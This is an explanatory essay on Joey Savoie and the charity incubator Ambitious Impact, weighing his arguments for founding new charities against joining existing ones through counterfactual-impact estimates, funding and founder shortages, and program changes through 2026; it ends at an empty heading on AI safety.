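# Joey Savoie and Ambitious Impact on founding organizations versus joining them

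## Who Joey Savoie is and what Ambitious Impact does

Joey Savoie is a charity founder and the co-founder of Ambitious Impact (AIM), a London nonprofit that recruits people to start new charities, trains them and gives them an idea to work on. He led it until December 2025. In those years, he and his staff also argued that people who want to do good should more often start organizations than take jobs in existing ones. "We're pretty pro starting versus joining," Savoie told a conference audience in London in 2018.

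The conference, EA Global, is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and carry out the ways of helping others that do the most good per unit of money or time. Its members disagree about what those are. Many work on global health and poverty, and others on reducing the suffering of farmed animals. Others are longtermists, who think improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists work on AI safety, which includes research, policy and field-building to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, though plenty of people worry about AI without being longtermists. Much of the debate takes place on the EA Forum, a public website where organizations announce projects and readers comment and vote.

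### From text messages to an incubator

Before AIM, Savoie co-founded Charity Science. 100&Change's short profile, *Joey Savoie*, describes it as increasing the amount of "counterfactual funding" that reached high-impact charities. Counterfactual impact, which matters throughout his later work, is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. If a donor was already going to give a charity $1,000, a fundraiser who collects that $1,000 for the same charity has had no counterfactual impact.

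In 2016 four full-time staff spent six months looking for a charity worth starting, working mainly from a list of charities that GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, wished existed. They decided to text parents in India reminders to have their children vaccinated, and launched Charity Science Health that summer to do it. Charity Science cited four randomized trials and two reviews in which reminders raised vaccination rates by 8.7 to 17.6 percentage points, and mentioned two small pilots that had found no significant effect. Joey Savoie (2016) reported in *Charity Science Health receives GiveWell Experimental grant and other updates* that GiveWell provided $200,000 for the first year and the EA community another $50,000.

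The charity's later record was mixed. GiveWell stopped supporting it in May 2019. GiveWell's last published estimate was that the program was about seven times as cost-effective as giving cash to poor households, somewhat below the charities it was then funding, and a proper trial would have been very expensive. GiveWell (2019) also saw no standout operational success and noted that the founders, Joey and Katherine Savoie, had moved on to a new project. GiveWell had made its earlier grants partly because of its good impression of them.

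The idea continued at Suvita, a vaccination charity that had come out of Savoie's new project in 2019 and merged with Charity Science Health in 2020. In April 2023 Suvita won a three-year GiveWell grant of $3.3 million. GiveWell's best guess, according to *Suvita* (2024), was that reminders raise vaccination rates by about 2 percentage points, far less than the trials of 2016 had suggested. But in the state of Maharashtra the reminders cost around 40 cents per child, and GiveWell rated the whole grant, which also pays for volunteer "immunization ambassadors", as 23 times as cost-effective as giving cash. Someone judging in 2019 whether founding Savoie's first health charity had been a good use of his time would have reached a quite different verdict from someone judging in 2023.

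The new project was Charity Entrepreneurship. The name dates from the 2016 research, but the permanent organization came two years later, after the research had led to a second charity that Savoie had not planned. This was Fortify Health, which works on adding iron to flour in India. Its founders took up one of the recommended ideas with his mentorship and seed money, and told him they thought they would not have started without that help. Other would-be founders were also asking for help, but the team had been able to support only two groups.

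In June 2018 Charity Entrepreneurship announced itself as an incubator, which would select founders, pair them, give them an idea, training and first funding, and launch new organizations. In the announcement Savoie compared this work with what he thought he would otherwise do, which was to found another charity himself. He estimated that a new charity needs three to eight years before it can run without its founders, while the incubator could launch two or three charities every year. In the time he would need to establish one charity, the incubator would launch between six (two a year for three years) and 24 (three a year for eight). He thought he might be an above-average founder, but not one worth six to 24 of the people he would train.

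The range favors the incubator because it attributes a whole team's work to Savoie and counts every charity launched, although he conceded in the same post that some of the founders would have gone ahead without him. If half of them would have, the range falls to between 3 and 12. That is still well above one, so the conclusion probably holds if the incubated charities are about as good as the one he would have built.

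### How the incubation program works

The staff start with research, looking for interventions that seem highly cost-effective and that hardly anyone is carrying out. In 2018, Savoie gave the example of malaria, which he considered a fine cause. But he would not have wanted anybody to start another bed-net charity, because the Against Malaria Foundation was already doing a good job. Tobacco taxation looked better to him, in the right country. Charity Entrepreneurship says each idea the program recommends is now based on 80 hours of research.

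In 2018, the team planned to study one cause area a year and then rotate, starting with animals. Savoie gave three reasons for not first deciding which cause was best. Becoming confident in an answer would take so long that the team could launch a good charity in each of the leading areas in the same time. Each area also has a limited number of people willing to found an organization in it. And rotation limits the damage if one of the team's basic beliefs turns out to be wrong.

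Ambitious Impact then selects people for each cohort of 10 to 18, starting with an application that takes about half an hour. In his 2018 talk, Savoie put personality ahead of degrees or experience in the field. He wanted people who were resilient, ambitious about results and, above all, self-motivated. His rough test was whether someone could finish a project, even an online course, that nobody else needed them to finish. Ambitious Impact has mostly looked for generalists of this kind, although it added a track for specialist founders in April 2026.

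Participants then spend two months training and pairing up. In the original design, the first month resembled a university course in skills such as cost-effectiveness analysis and fundraising, and participants tried working with different partners on exercises. In the second month they settled into pairs, each pair with an idea, and began work with help from people who had already founded charities. The program still lasts two months, now mostly online with two weeks in London, and pays a stipend for living costs.

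Founders seek seed funding at the end of the program. Under the 2018 plan, grants of about $50,000, depending on how many charities applied, would support founders for six months while they became experts in their narrow subject, before they looked for outside funders. Founders now pitch to a network of donors for grants of $100,000 to $200,000, but a pitch can fail, so a place in the program does not guarantee funding. Founders continue to receive mentoring and introductions to later funders after launch.

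By early 2024 the program had launched 31 projects in five years. The total since 2018 is now more than 50 charities and more than 100 founders, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Join our Incubation Program*. One cohort produced nine charities in the spring of 2024, a record at the time, while the cohort announced in December 2025 produced four. The incubator relies on philanthropic funding. By July 2022 it had received nearly $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's largest funders, and over $1 million from Effective Altruism Funds.

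Most of the charities work in global health and development or animal welfare. The EA Forum's reference page *Ambitious Impact* also lists biosecurity, "EA meta" (organizations that serve the movement), and a few charities in mental wellbeing and climate change. For 2026, AIM planned two rounds on farmed animals and global health, and its *Want to start a philanthropic organization* announced an extra round to launch three to five organizations that would make philanthropy more effective. Neither the Forum page nor the 2026 plans include AI safety, and Forum users have been asking why AIM leaves it out since at least 2023.

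### The wider organization and Founding to Give

In February 2024 Charity Entrepreneurship renamed itself Ambitious Impact and kept the old name for its incubation program. It made the change because it had started training grantmakers and researchers and was about to incubate groups that raise money for effective charities. *Ambitious Impact (AIM)* (Ambitious Impact, Joey Savoie and Karolina Sarek, 2024), which explains the change, calls nonprofit entrepreneurship a "low-absorbency career path", one with room for few people. The organization wanted to offer something else to the hundreds of talented applicants who were not quite right for it.

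One of Ambitious Impact's programs, Founding to Give, opened in March 2024. The 12-week program helped people start for-profit companies and donate much of the proceeds, and applicants needed neither a team nor an idea. Savoie explained the reasoning that October in *Building backwards*. He argued that founding a charity might be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars in donations per person, but the world can't start thousands of charities at once. Founding a company to give might be worth only $50,000 per person, a number he made up for illustration, but it could take in 500 people because the for-profit world has no such limit.

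The actual program stayed much smaller. Over two cohorts it drew more than 3,000 applications, accepted 38 founders and launched 24 startups. All 38 founders pledged to donate half of what they made from selling their companies. In June 2026 AIM announced that it would not run another round for now. It praised the founders, several of whom had gone on to leading startup accelerators. But it had concluded that the best version of a donate-the-proceeds program would be based somewhere like San Francisco and back hundreds of companies a year, which is far from what a charity incubator is good at. The staff had also seen AI disrupt how investors value software companies, making returns that were always concentrated in a few big winners even harder to predict. This doesn't refute Savoie's point about absorbency, but it does suggest that the room exists only for an organization built to work at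 a much larger scale.

### Savoie's departure and Elevate Philanthropy

Joey Savoie announced on 15 March 2025 that he would step down as chief executive of Ambitious Impact (AIM) after about seven years and move to the board. He gave three main reasons: AIM's stability, his counterfactual impact, and his fit for the role of founder versus CEO. The first two are related, because a more stable organization is more likely to do nearly as well under a good successor, so any particular leader adds less by staying.

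He explained the third in an essay, *Founder vs. CEO*. With three to nine staff, the founders do most things themselves and solve problems nobody has faced before. At ten to twenty, the organization adds a layer of managers. Beyond twenty, the chief executive mostly manages personnel and processes and wins the board's agreement. Founders tend to be "spiky", very strong in some respects and weak in others, while the later job requires more even abilities. Savoie placed himself firmly in the first stage. He added that at the charities AIM had launched, half of the founders typically leave within five years.

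AIM considered over 100 candidates before naming Samantha Kagel chief executive from 1 December 2025 (AIM, 2025). She had worked at Google and as a consultant to nonprofits before joining AIM, where she had filled nearly every kind of role and had spent the previous year and a half running the incubation program as chief programs officer. Although AIM's purpose is to produce founders, its new chief executive joined the organization rather than founding it. If half of all founders leave within five years, the charities they start will need many more people who can join and later lead them.

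Savoie went back to founding with Elevate Philanthropy, a consultancy for donors and foundations, which he introduced in *My Career Plan* in January 2026. He plans for it to have a staff of three to six. It takes on projects of 30 to 300 hours whose results several funders can use, such as building a system to evaluate one foundation's grants and publishing the methods for others. A book on philanthropy followed in February and Elevate's first public report in March. Savoie remains a trustee of AIM.

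Savoie's post compares starting a consultancy with two alternatives. His next-best option was to found a company and give away what he earned. He wrote that each of the projects he had lined up, roughly one a month, would do more good than donating his upper-bound estimate of those earnings, but he published no figures. A reader on the Forum asked how he had reached this conclusion and whether he had converted the projects into dollars given to GiveWell's top charities. The question was reasonable because the value of advice depends on what the donor would have done without it, which is much harder to observe than a company's sale price. Savoie spent a couple of sentences on the other alternative, a job at an existing consultancy. He thought that work meant to benefit many funders at once would be easier from outside an established organization, and he missed working in small teams.

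Most people in his audience face that second choice, and it depends on temperament as much as on estimates of impact. In *Should you start a nonprofit or join one*, a co-founder of the animal welfare nonprofit Hive recalls Savoie's line that charity founders can choose their own working hours as long as they choose all of them, and adds that nearly every hardship of the job would attract someone else to it. Even for a person who would thrive as a founder, comparing the options involves two unknowns: how much a new charity would add beyond what its donors, staff and other possible founders would have achieved without it, and how much a new employee would add beyond what the next-best candidate would have. Would a given person do more good by founding or by joining, and compared with what alternative?

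## The case for founding rather than joining

Savoie recommends founding to people with the temperament for it. He made the case in May 2018 in *Why founding charities is one of the highest impact things one can do*, a post on the EA Forum, and again in his London talk later that year. In the talk, he said he was using "cluster thinking", which means looking at a question from several angles to see whether they agree, instead of relying on one chain of reasoning in which every step has to hold. One weak premise therefore doesn't defeat his case, but several of his angles share an assumption about where a new charity's money would otherwise have gone, and most of the objections concern that assumption.

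### 1. The best charities do far more good than average ones

Savoie estimated that a top charity is 10 to 1,000 times as effective as an average one. Estimates vary widely even among the charities recommended by GiveWell or by Animal Charity Evaluators, its counterpart for animal charities. A founder therefore has a chance at a very large success. His examples were a 10% chance of founding a GiveWell-recommended charity and a 0.001% chance of founding the next Oxfam.

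A spread that wide is just as good a reason to join or donate to one of the best charities. A reader on the Forum also questioned whether the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) belonged among Savoie's examples, arguing that if AMF had never existed, the movement would have found some other charity to call the most effective. For donors like these, AMF's founder added only the difference in effectiveness between bed nets and the runner-up, which is much smaller than the difference between bed nets and an average charity. Savoie replied that the founder, Rob Mather, had considered tuberculosis, fresh water and landmines before choosing bed nets, and had looked for a problem that was big, needed help and might be fixable. This answers the reader's other suggestion, that AMF had got lucky, but not the point about the runner-up.

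### 2. Few founders start from the evidence, so gaps remain

This claim is older than the incubator. In *Why charity entrepreneurship?*, Greig, Savoie and Savoie (2015) argued that most founders begin with an exciting idea or a pet theory, and that even some of GiveWell's top charities had found a cost-effective program by circumstance. They inferred from GiveWell's wish list of charities that if they didn't start one, nobody else might for a long time. By 2018 Savoie counted 25 ideas on GiveWell's list and 17 on a similar one from Animal Charity Evaluators. He thought that having so few competitors made it much easier to found a high-impact charity than an equally successful company.

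Someone in the London audience raised the opposite concern, that too many small charities were each working on small parts of the same big problems. Savoie answered that almost all of them are tiny, with budgets under about $50,000, and cover very little of any problem. That reasonably supports the claim that gaps remain, but it should also worry anyone thinking of founding a charity. In *Should you become a charity entrepreneur?* (Greenberg, 2023), Savoie told the podcast host Spencer Greenberg that charities rarely fail outright and that a big share of them "limp along forever" on a tiny budget. The founder of a charity like that would probably have done more good as an employee at a better organization.

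*Everything is neglected* (Savoie, 2026) is about how donors should compare causes and, despite its title, does not repeat the claim about gaps. Almost any cause looks neglected compared with what it would take to solve it, or with some better-funded cause, so Savoie advises donors to compare only the causes they are choosing between. He also writes that charitable giving has stayed at around 2% of income for decades, and that a charity that raises a dollar is normally diverting it from another charity.

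This undercuts part of the London talk, where he pointed out that the world has many malaria charities and still has hundreds of thousands of malaria deaths a year. By his 2026 standard, one could say something similar about nearly every problem, so the malaria example doesn't show where a new charity would help. The objection doesn't affect the narrower claim that few founders search the evidence for good ideas nobody is carrying out.

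### 3. Existing organizations are hard to change from inside

Savoie uses GiveWell as an example. Its founders, Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky, could have joined Charity Navigator, an older charity rater, and tried to change its methods, but he thinks this would have been much less efficient. In his experience, people find it difficult or impossible to transform an institution, especially a large one, unless they get a position near the top. He offers no data beyond this experience, and GiveWell is a favorable example because it is already known to have succeeded.

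A more serious limitation is that the argument only covers people who join an organization to reform it. Someone who takes a job at AMF doesn't need to change it. Savoie seems to accept at least part of this. A questioner in London cited an earlier speaker, Dr. Glennerster, who had advised young people to spend time in an effective organization first, and Savoie said this "helps a lot". He tells students to care more about an organization's quality than about whether its field is related, since learning AMF's management practices would be among the best ways to prepare for founding. But he doubts the value of specialized experience. One founder might arrive with five of the hundred skills the job requires and another with nine, and both would still have more than ninety to learn.

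Other people join a good organization for its own sake. One Forum user chose the events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's conferences, over independent research on AI strategy, helping young AI safety groups, or starting a community-building project. About a year later, they were roughly 60% confident that they had chosen well. In the job, they had received regular feedback from very competent colleagues, had a manager who could help when they panicked about a project, and had private healthcare during a long recovery from a concussion. They had also learned a lot about how organizations work, such as whom to approach at a large funder and what to send.

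The same person also argued more generally that changing the world takes prolonged effort by a group, and that groups often get better as they grow. For example, a colleague who had learned to help local organizers run conferences, and had written handbooks for them, could now support seven or more conferences a year, each at a much lower cost.

Savoie responds to arguments from scale by saying that large organizations do too many things. If a big charity runs 25 programs, he told Greenberg, a small one running only the best of the 25 will be more cost-effective. In September 2025, answering Forum readers in *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie*, he added that AIM's charities typically do things at about half the price of larger organizations, though he cited no figures. Both sides can be right, because an organization can grow either by repeating one activity many times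 or by adding new ones. A person with a job offer would do well to ask which of these the organization plans to do.

### 4. A founder redirects other people's money and work

Even a very talented person works 40 to 60 hours a week and, by Savoie's estimate, can generally earn less than $500,000. A small charity with five staff and a budget of $1 million has much more time and money to use. If someone founded a charity 1.5 times as good as the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) and AMF's future donors switched to it, their money would do 50% more good. In London, Savoie argued that even a 1% improvement matters when the sums run to millions. A founder also creates jobs for people who would happily work at a high-impact charity but would never start one.

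Charity Entrepreneurship's *Why founding charities is one of the highest impact things one can do*, the copy of Savoie's post on the incubator's site, includes the main objection to founding. Founders who hire and raise money only within effective altruism have to compare their charity with wherever those people would otherwise have worked or donated, which is sometimes a very good alternative. Savoie answered that a charity can often find staff and money outside the movement.

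AIM's charities have only partly succeeded in attracting money that would otherwise have done less good. Before choosing a job at Kaya Guides, a mental health charity, over an offer from Founding to Give, one person calculated from grant data that Open Philanthropy and GiveWell had supplied about two-thirds of the incubated charities' funding. Both funders already look hard for the most cost-effective use of their money, so a dollar from either would probably have done a lot of good anyway. In 2025, a reader asked Savoie which early assumption had proved completely wrong. One of his answers was that he had focused too much on the EA movement and built too few strong relationships outside it.

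### 5. People with little experience have succeeded

Savoie listed eight organizations whose founders had less than four years' experience in a closely related field. They included GiveWell, AMF, the Good Food Institute, his own Charity Science Health, and Fortify Health, the flour-fortification charity he had mentored. A month later, in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Why EAs in particular are good people to start charities*, he explained why this might not be a fluke. He judged that founders from the movement are better at choosing what to work on and more willing to measure results, but worse at management, which he considered their biggest weakness and hard to teach. He was less worried about expertise, because a founder needs to know only a narrow subject. The research on text-message vaccination reminders in poor countries, for example, is limited enough for a newcomer to master in months.

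A reader of the May post suspected survivorship bias, since founding a charity will look easier than it is if nobody talks about the ones that failed. Savoie called this fair and said many of the failures were small projects or ended at an early stage, so they never became full-scale charities. He thought that was also a concern, and that people should shut down established charities and count them as failures more often. The same reader pointed out that several of the successes were offshoots of one another. For instance, the careers organization 80,000 Hours was a sister charity of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income. Savoie agreed that a second charity may be easier to found than a first, but said there were lots of first-time successes as well.

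Savoie regarded Fortify Health as fairly separate from Charity Science Health because he had spent few hours on it. But he provided its seed money, and he later wrote in a comment under *Why EAs in particular are good people to start charities* that he had also helped choose the intervention, introduced the founders to each other and advised them for about five hours a week over six months. Fortify Health is therefore better evidence for incubation than for what newcomers can do alone. At least two of the eight on his list were promising starts rather than successes. Fortify Health was less than six months old when he listed it, and a year later GiveWell gave up on evaluating Charity Science Health as a possible top charity.

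The incubator can offer better evidence because it knows how many charities it has launched. In 2023 Savoie told Greenberg that of every five charities, typically two become big successes, two make some progress but may have stalled, and one shuts down. This was AIM's internal assessment. In the 2025 question session, Savoie said that about a third become field-leading, compared with about a tenth of the charities started by other founders in the movement or through other incubators. He gave no data for either fraction.

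The case for founding depends a good deal on who decides what counts as field-leading. AIM thinks external reviews are usually the best way to judge this, but acknowledges that they differ in method, depth and focus. Giving What We Can notes on its page about the program, *AIM*, that evaluators have supported some of the charities, but that it knew of no direct evaluation of the program itself.

Savoie also admitted that part of the advantage is reputation. Some funders he knows are much more excited about an AIM charity than about an identical one from outside the program, and he thinks talented job applicants feel the same way. A charity with this advantage may come to lead its field partly because of where it started. AIM also selects its founders strictly, and some of them would have beaten the one-in-ten rate without it. The comparison can help someone choose between founding with AIM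 and founding alone, but not between founding and joining.

Savoie said in the same session that he used to overvalue knowledge of the field and undervalue hard work, and that academics have struggled in the program while entrepreneurs have done very well. But he also compared the program to a PhD, best suited to someone who has worked directly on impact for a long time, which is a higher bar than he set in 2018.

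### The 2018 estimates

In London Savoie gave two figures for what this work is worth. The larger came from Peter Hurford, who now goes by Peter Wildeford and wrote as one of the team behind Charity Science Health. Wildeford (2016), in *What is the expected value of creating a GiveWell top charity?*, started from GiveWell's own prediction that the charity had a 15% chance of becoming a top charity by the end of 2019. He split this into a 5% chance of receiving a third of the roughly $80 million a year that top charities might share, and a 10% chance of receiving 5% of it:

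- 0.05 × 0.33 × $80 million = $1.32 million a year
- 0.10 × 0.05 × $80 million = $0.40 million a year

Together that is $1.72 million a year, which he gave as $344,000 per person. This implies a team of five, though he had divided an earlier figure by three. In a fuller simulation, he estimated that the work of each full-time team member, including junior staff and volunteers, was worth as much as donating $400,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities, with a 95% interval from $220,000 to $720,000. Giving all the credit to senior staff raised the figure ninefold, to $3.7 million, without any change in the charity's work.

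Savoie quoted the $400,000 figure and said it was for an average staff member, not a founder. The in-house model gave a lower figure, $200,000, because it allowed for the chance that a new charity would never get as far as Charity Science Health already had. He called both figures quite conservative.

They are less conservative than they sound. Wildeford had warned that his estimate didn't account for double counting, since much of the charity's impact would come from moving other people's donations. In his illustration, AMF does four times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, and a new charity does twice as much. If the new charity takes $9.5 million of GiveDirectly's funding, the gain is equal to an extra $2.375 million for AMF, or 25 cents for every dollar moved. If it takes the money from AMF instead, every dollar moved does half as much good as before.

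Wildeford's rough guess was that Charity Science Health would be about as cost-effective as the average top charity, so he expected no practical benefit from redirecting money between them. Nearly all the value would then have to come from money that would not otherwise have gone to a comparable charity. Yet the $344,000 figure includes the new charity's whole expected share of GiveWell's money. Charity Science Health never became a top charity, but failure was the most likely outcome, at 85%, so this is little evidence for or against the model.

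### A worked example

A simple formula makes it easier to see what the decision depends on:

*Value of founding = (probability of success × money moved × gain per dollar) − value of the next-best job*

The gain per dollar is how much more good the money does at the new charity than where it would otherwise have gone. In an invented example, two founders each spend five years on a charity that has a one-in-three chance of success. If it succeeds, it moves $12 million over its lifetime and is as good as GiveWell's top charities. The founders split the credit equally, so each can expect to move $2 million (a third of $6 million). The table gives the net value to each founder, in dollars donated to top charities, for different alternatives.

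| Where the money would have gone | Gain per dollar | Next-best job worth $100,000 a year | Next-best job worth $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary charity, 5% as good | 0.95 | +$1.4 million | +$0.4 million |
| A decent charity, half as good | 0.50 | +$0.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| A strong charity, 90% as good | 0.10 | −$0.3 million | −$1.3 million |

These assumptions somewhat favor founding. They give none of the credit to the charity's employees and treat failed charities as costing nothing. The $12 million figure is not low either. By 2025 the 50 or so charities from the program had raised over $68 million, according to Giving What We Can. If a third of them had raised all of it, that would be about $4 million each so far, although many are still young. However, the formula leaves out the benefits of founding a charity that fails. Savoie mentions skills in budgeting,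 fundraising and management, and lessons for others. His team published a long report on a project that hadn't worked, and he says tens of organizations learned from it.

Only the gain per dollar can make the first part of the formula negative. This happens when a charity's donors would otherwise have funded something better, and the charity then does more harm if it grows than if it stays small. Savoie made a similar point to Greenberg, saying that a charity that merely pulls funding from others has to beat the median charity to be worth existing. A charity that relies on grants from GiveWell probably belongs near the bottom of the table, and one that persuades a government or an ordinary foundation to fund it belongs nearer the top. One Forum commenter guessed that a dollar raised from other foundations or individuals might have five to ten times the counterfactual impact of a dollar from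 GiveWell, and was surprised that nobody had researched the question properly.

The value of the next-best job matters just as much. In 2025 a reader asked Savoie how much someone would have to donate before he would advise them to keep earning rather than apply to the incubator. He said the choice starts to become unclear at $200,000 to $500,000 a year. In the example, a person who could donate $200,000 a year gives up $1 million in donations over five years, so founding breaks even only if the charity's donors' money does at least twice as much good as it would have done elsewhere. At $500,000 a year the founder gives up $2.5 million, which is more than the charity could be worth even if its donors' money would otherwise have done no good. Someone with a job offer from a good charity has no such figure and can only guess at what they would give up.

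## Whether founders are the scarce resource

Savoie's case for founding assumes that good founders are hard to find. If they were easy to find, a new founder would mostly displace someone who would have done the job about as well, which people in the movement call replaceability. But people who complain of a shortage may mean different things. A field short of founders has good ideas and willing donors but too few people to start organizations. In a field short of money, founders wait for funding or their young charities stall. In a field short of managers, organizations can afford to grow but can't find people to run the larger teams. In a field short of jobs, employers turn away people they would be happy to hire. A field can have several of these shortages at once, and people often cite evidence of one when arguing about another.

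### An early complaint and the argument over pay

Savoie was already complaining of a talent shortage when he ran Charity Science. In *Talent gaps from the perspective of a talent limited organization*, he argued that groups building the EA community counted the wrong things, such as how many people came to events or pledged 10% of their income. He needed a few excellent people, mostly for senior positions. He thought one such person would do more for his organization, or for starting a new one, than any number of donors and volunteers. A recent charity had launched only because enough strong people applied, and other ideas still had nobody to carry them out. He suggested creating an organization devoted solely to finding good founders for a single cause, such as poverty, animal rights or AI.

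Some readers blamed the pay. Savoie answered that Charity Science had tried salaries from $10,000 to $50,000, and that higher pay hadn't brought in more people with the traits it wanted. Someone who had followed the organization closely couldn't remember it ever offering anywhere near $50,000. Charity Science usually advertised jobs without listing a salary and asked its strongest candidates, late in the interviews, what pay they were looking for. This might show whether candidates who wanted more pay were better, but it leaves out people who knew the organization's reputation for tiny salaries and never applied. As a better test, Savoie then proposed advertising the next senior job at $50,000 to $100,000. He expected more applications but still no more than two people worth considering, and possibly none.

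In August 2026 Ambitious Impact (AIM) conceded much of what those readers had argued. At least three times in the previous 18 months, it had lost its preferred candidate over a salary difference of about £5,000 a year. Salary was also the most common reason promising people gave for turning down its approaches. In a staff survey, 47% said they relied on a partner, family or friends to make their finances work. AIM concluded that low pay selects partly for people who care about the mission and partly for people who can afford to accept it. Its full-time London salaries, which had been roughly £42,000 to £55,000, now range from £40,000 to £90,000 depending on need.

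These facts concern AIM's staff years later, so they can't establish why Charity Science struggled to hire, but they do make Savoie's confidence look misplaced. The evidence about founders is thinner. AIM noticed that founders in very different circumstances had been paying themselves similar salaries, and it suspects that some people who needed more money never founded anything. Some of the founder shortage may therefore have arisen because potential founders couldn't live on the pay. AIM has since replaced the program's flat stipend of £1,900 a month with an amount participants choose, and expects most to choose between $2,000 and $5,000.

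### Funding overtakes founders in 2024

For most of the incubator's history, Savoie thought a shortage of people was the main limit on the number of good new charities. In March 2024 he changed his mind. *The current limiting factor for new charities* (Savoie 2024) reported that AIM had launched about five charities a year in 2021 and 2022 and eight in 2023, and might launch 10 to 12 in 2024. AIM had received more and stronger applications and had, if anything, raised its standards, though Savoie didn't think the trend was very reliable. The forecast seems to have been about right, since the program's total rose from 31 in early 2024 to more than 50 by August 2025.

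Meanwhile, funding had become scarcer. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had been a major source of EA funding, had mostly supported causes unrelated to AIM's, but its collapse left other organizations looking for new donors. Savoie worried most about seed grants and mid-stage funding, which supports a charity between its first grant and the arrival of large funders, roughly in years two to four. He advised the average Forum reader to consider joining AIM's network of seed donors.

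That October, Vasco Grilo, a commenter on the Forum, reasoned that if money was the limit, AIM presumably had good founders it couldn't afford to launch, and asked how much more money it would need to accept the next one. Savoie replied that AIM wasn't turning away people who met its criteria. The main change was that his staff spent less time on outreach and research and more on finding money for young charities. AIM had also become more likely to discourage experiments, such as people founding alone.

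He said AIM spends about $150,000 to get a charity started and seed donors give another $150,000. The charity may then need $300,000 a year for three more years, and his concern was this $900,000. He guessed that one additional founder was worth about as much as donating $1 million a year to AIM's charities and others at that stage. The figure might be half as large for animal welfare or mental health, twice as large for global health, and four times as large for organizations that serve the EA movement. A founder in the top third would be worth twice as much as an average one.

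Grilo asked whether this compared a founder with nobody or with the best applicant AIM had rejected. If the rejected applicant would have been worth $500,000 a year, the accepted one adds only the other $500,000, and should stay in a well-paid job if that would let them donate more than that. Savoie answered that AIM wouldn't accept the next person down the list, so the right comparison was with nobody.

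A founder can add less than a charity's whole impact even when nobody else would have taken their place. If the charity never launched, other young charities could compete for the $900,000 it would have raised, and Savoie says they need the money. His $1 million figure may already allow for this, since he reached it after discussing the gap, but he didn't show the calculation.

The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the claim that money had become the limit. AIM normally launches charities with two founders, who at $1 million each would be worth $2 million a year, enough to cover the yearly needs of more than six young charities. If starting one charity is worth as much as fully funding six, founders still look much scarcer than money. The change in 2024 was probably smaller than it sounded. Founders likely remained very valuable, but AIM's staff could do more good by looking for donors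 than for still more founders. Savoie later thought the choice between founding and donating becomes unclear at $200,000 to $500,000 a year. That is well below $1 million, although an applicant can't count on getting in or on being an average founder.

### The missing animal founders

By September 2025, AIM was short of founders again, at least for animal charities. Williamson and Farestvedt (2025), in *Charity Entrepreneurship is bottlenecked by a lack of great animal founders*, reported that AIM had hoped to launch three animal charities from the previous year's recruitment and had launched one. Most applicants preferred global health. The animal movement is smaller and somewhat younger, with fewer organizations where people can learn to lead. AIM now had four animal charity ideas, two of them left over from 2024, and the capacity to launch them all, but it expected to struggle to find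 founders.

Strong candidates often asked Williamson, AIM's director of recruitment, whether someone nearly as good would take their place if they said no. He told them that AIM would more likely have "one fewer person in the cohort". Turning down an offer may also prevent someone else's charity, because founders need partners. With so few animal founders in the cohort, those who did join had fewer potential partners, which contributed to two of them not founding anything.

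Jeffrey Kursonis, a social entrepreneur, thought AIM had created its own shortage. He asked why it didn't accept more of the applicants it rejected when it had places to fill. He compared AIM to a record label, which signs 25 bands knowing that only a few will have hits, because nobody can predict which ones. He also pointed to all the rejected people who later became great leaders. Another commenter replied that books on leadership rarely mention people who were rightly rejected, or those who were accepted and then failed.

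A commenter called Jason gave the fullest answer. The money that goes to AIM's young charities would often have gone to charities recommended by GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators, which are already very good. He guessed, with low confidence, that AIM's charities were only slightly more cost-effective. If the advantage is 10%, for example, a rejected applicant's charity needs to be only a little worse than AIM's average for donors to do better by giving to the recommended charities instead. A label can also spend the profits from one hit on the next 25 bands, but donors don't get their money back when a charity succeeds.

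Jason's argument is strong where the money is scarce and has good alternative uses. It is weaker, as he acknowledged, for costs that AIM has already paid by the time it chooses people. Filling an empty seat in a training session is cheap compared with the $900,000 the charity needs later, so AIM could in principle train more people and let funders reject more of them. Whether this would uncover many good founders depends on how often AIM rejects the wrong people. Williamson was sure that it makes such mistakes but believed they were fairly few. Neither he nor Kursonis cited any record of what rejected applicants went on to do, which would be the obvious evidence.

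### What AIM changed in 2026

In the case of salt, the shortage seems to be of a particular kind of founder. AIM estimates that persuading food companies in Indonesia to use less salt would cost $1 for each year of healthy life saved, among the best figures it has calculated. It offered the idea to five consecutive cohorts but never found the right founders. In April 2026, *Introducing the Specialist Founder Track of Charity Entrepreneurship Incubation Program* invited people with careers in public health policy to apply to found that charity. A second place was for someone with a background in foreign aid. AIM had launched a charity to improve aid spending after recommending the idea in 2022, but it closed in 2024 because it found it very hard to persuade agencies where it had no prior relationships. Savoie had argued in 2018 that newcomers could master a narrow subject in months. But they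 can't build ten years of contacts in a health ministry that quickly, so more bright generalists wouldn't help much with these ideas.

Ambitious Impact (AIM) wrote in May 2026 that a lack of top founders and mid-stage funding had limited it to two to four new animal charities a year, but that both problems were easing. It said that a recent cohort had attracted an unusually high number of strong applicants interested in animals, and that the EA Animal Welfare Fund had received more money in six months than in the previous six years. These claims come from recruitment posts, and AIM has a reason to tell possible applicants both that it badly needs them and that this is an excellent time to apply, so its launches are better evidence.

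AIM then opened its first animal-only round, which starts in February 2027. *AIM's new approach to incubating for the animals* explains that most founders will receive a problem instead of a finished idea, plus three funded months to look for a solution. AIM suspects that many excellent founders never applied because they wanted to find the solution themselves. Kursonis made a similar complaint the year before, though he also wanted founders to choose their own causes. Offers go out in December 2026, so it's too early to know whether the new design attracts more of these founders. AIM's post also includes charities that would bring in or train talent among its examples of promising projects, because a shortage of senior judgment and management often limits the animal movement's growth.

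The discontinued Founding to Give program received thousands of applications, which suggests that plenty of people want to start a company for good causes, although not that many of them would be good at running a charity. In *AIM's Founding to Give Program*, Baas and T.K. (2026) reported that before the program, the median founder estimated a 65% to 75% chance of founding something within three years anyway. Without the program, founders expected to donate roughly 10% of what they made from selling their companies, compared with the 50% they pledged. By their own estimates, the program changed where the money would go much more than whether they became founders. If charity founders are similar, which nobody has shown, an incubator improves the supply of founders mainly by redirecting people who were already likely to start something.

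### AI safety: founders, or somewhere to work?

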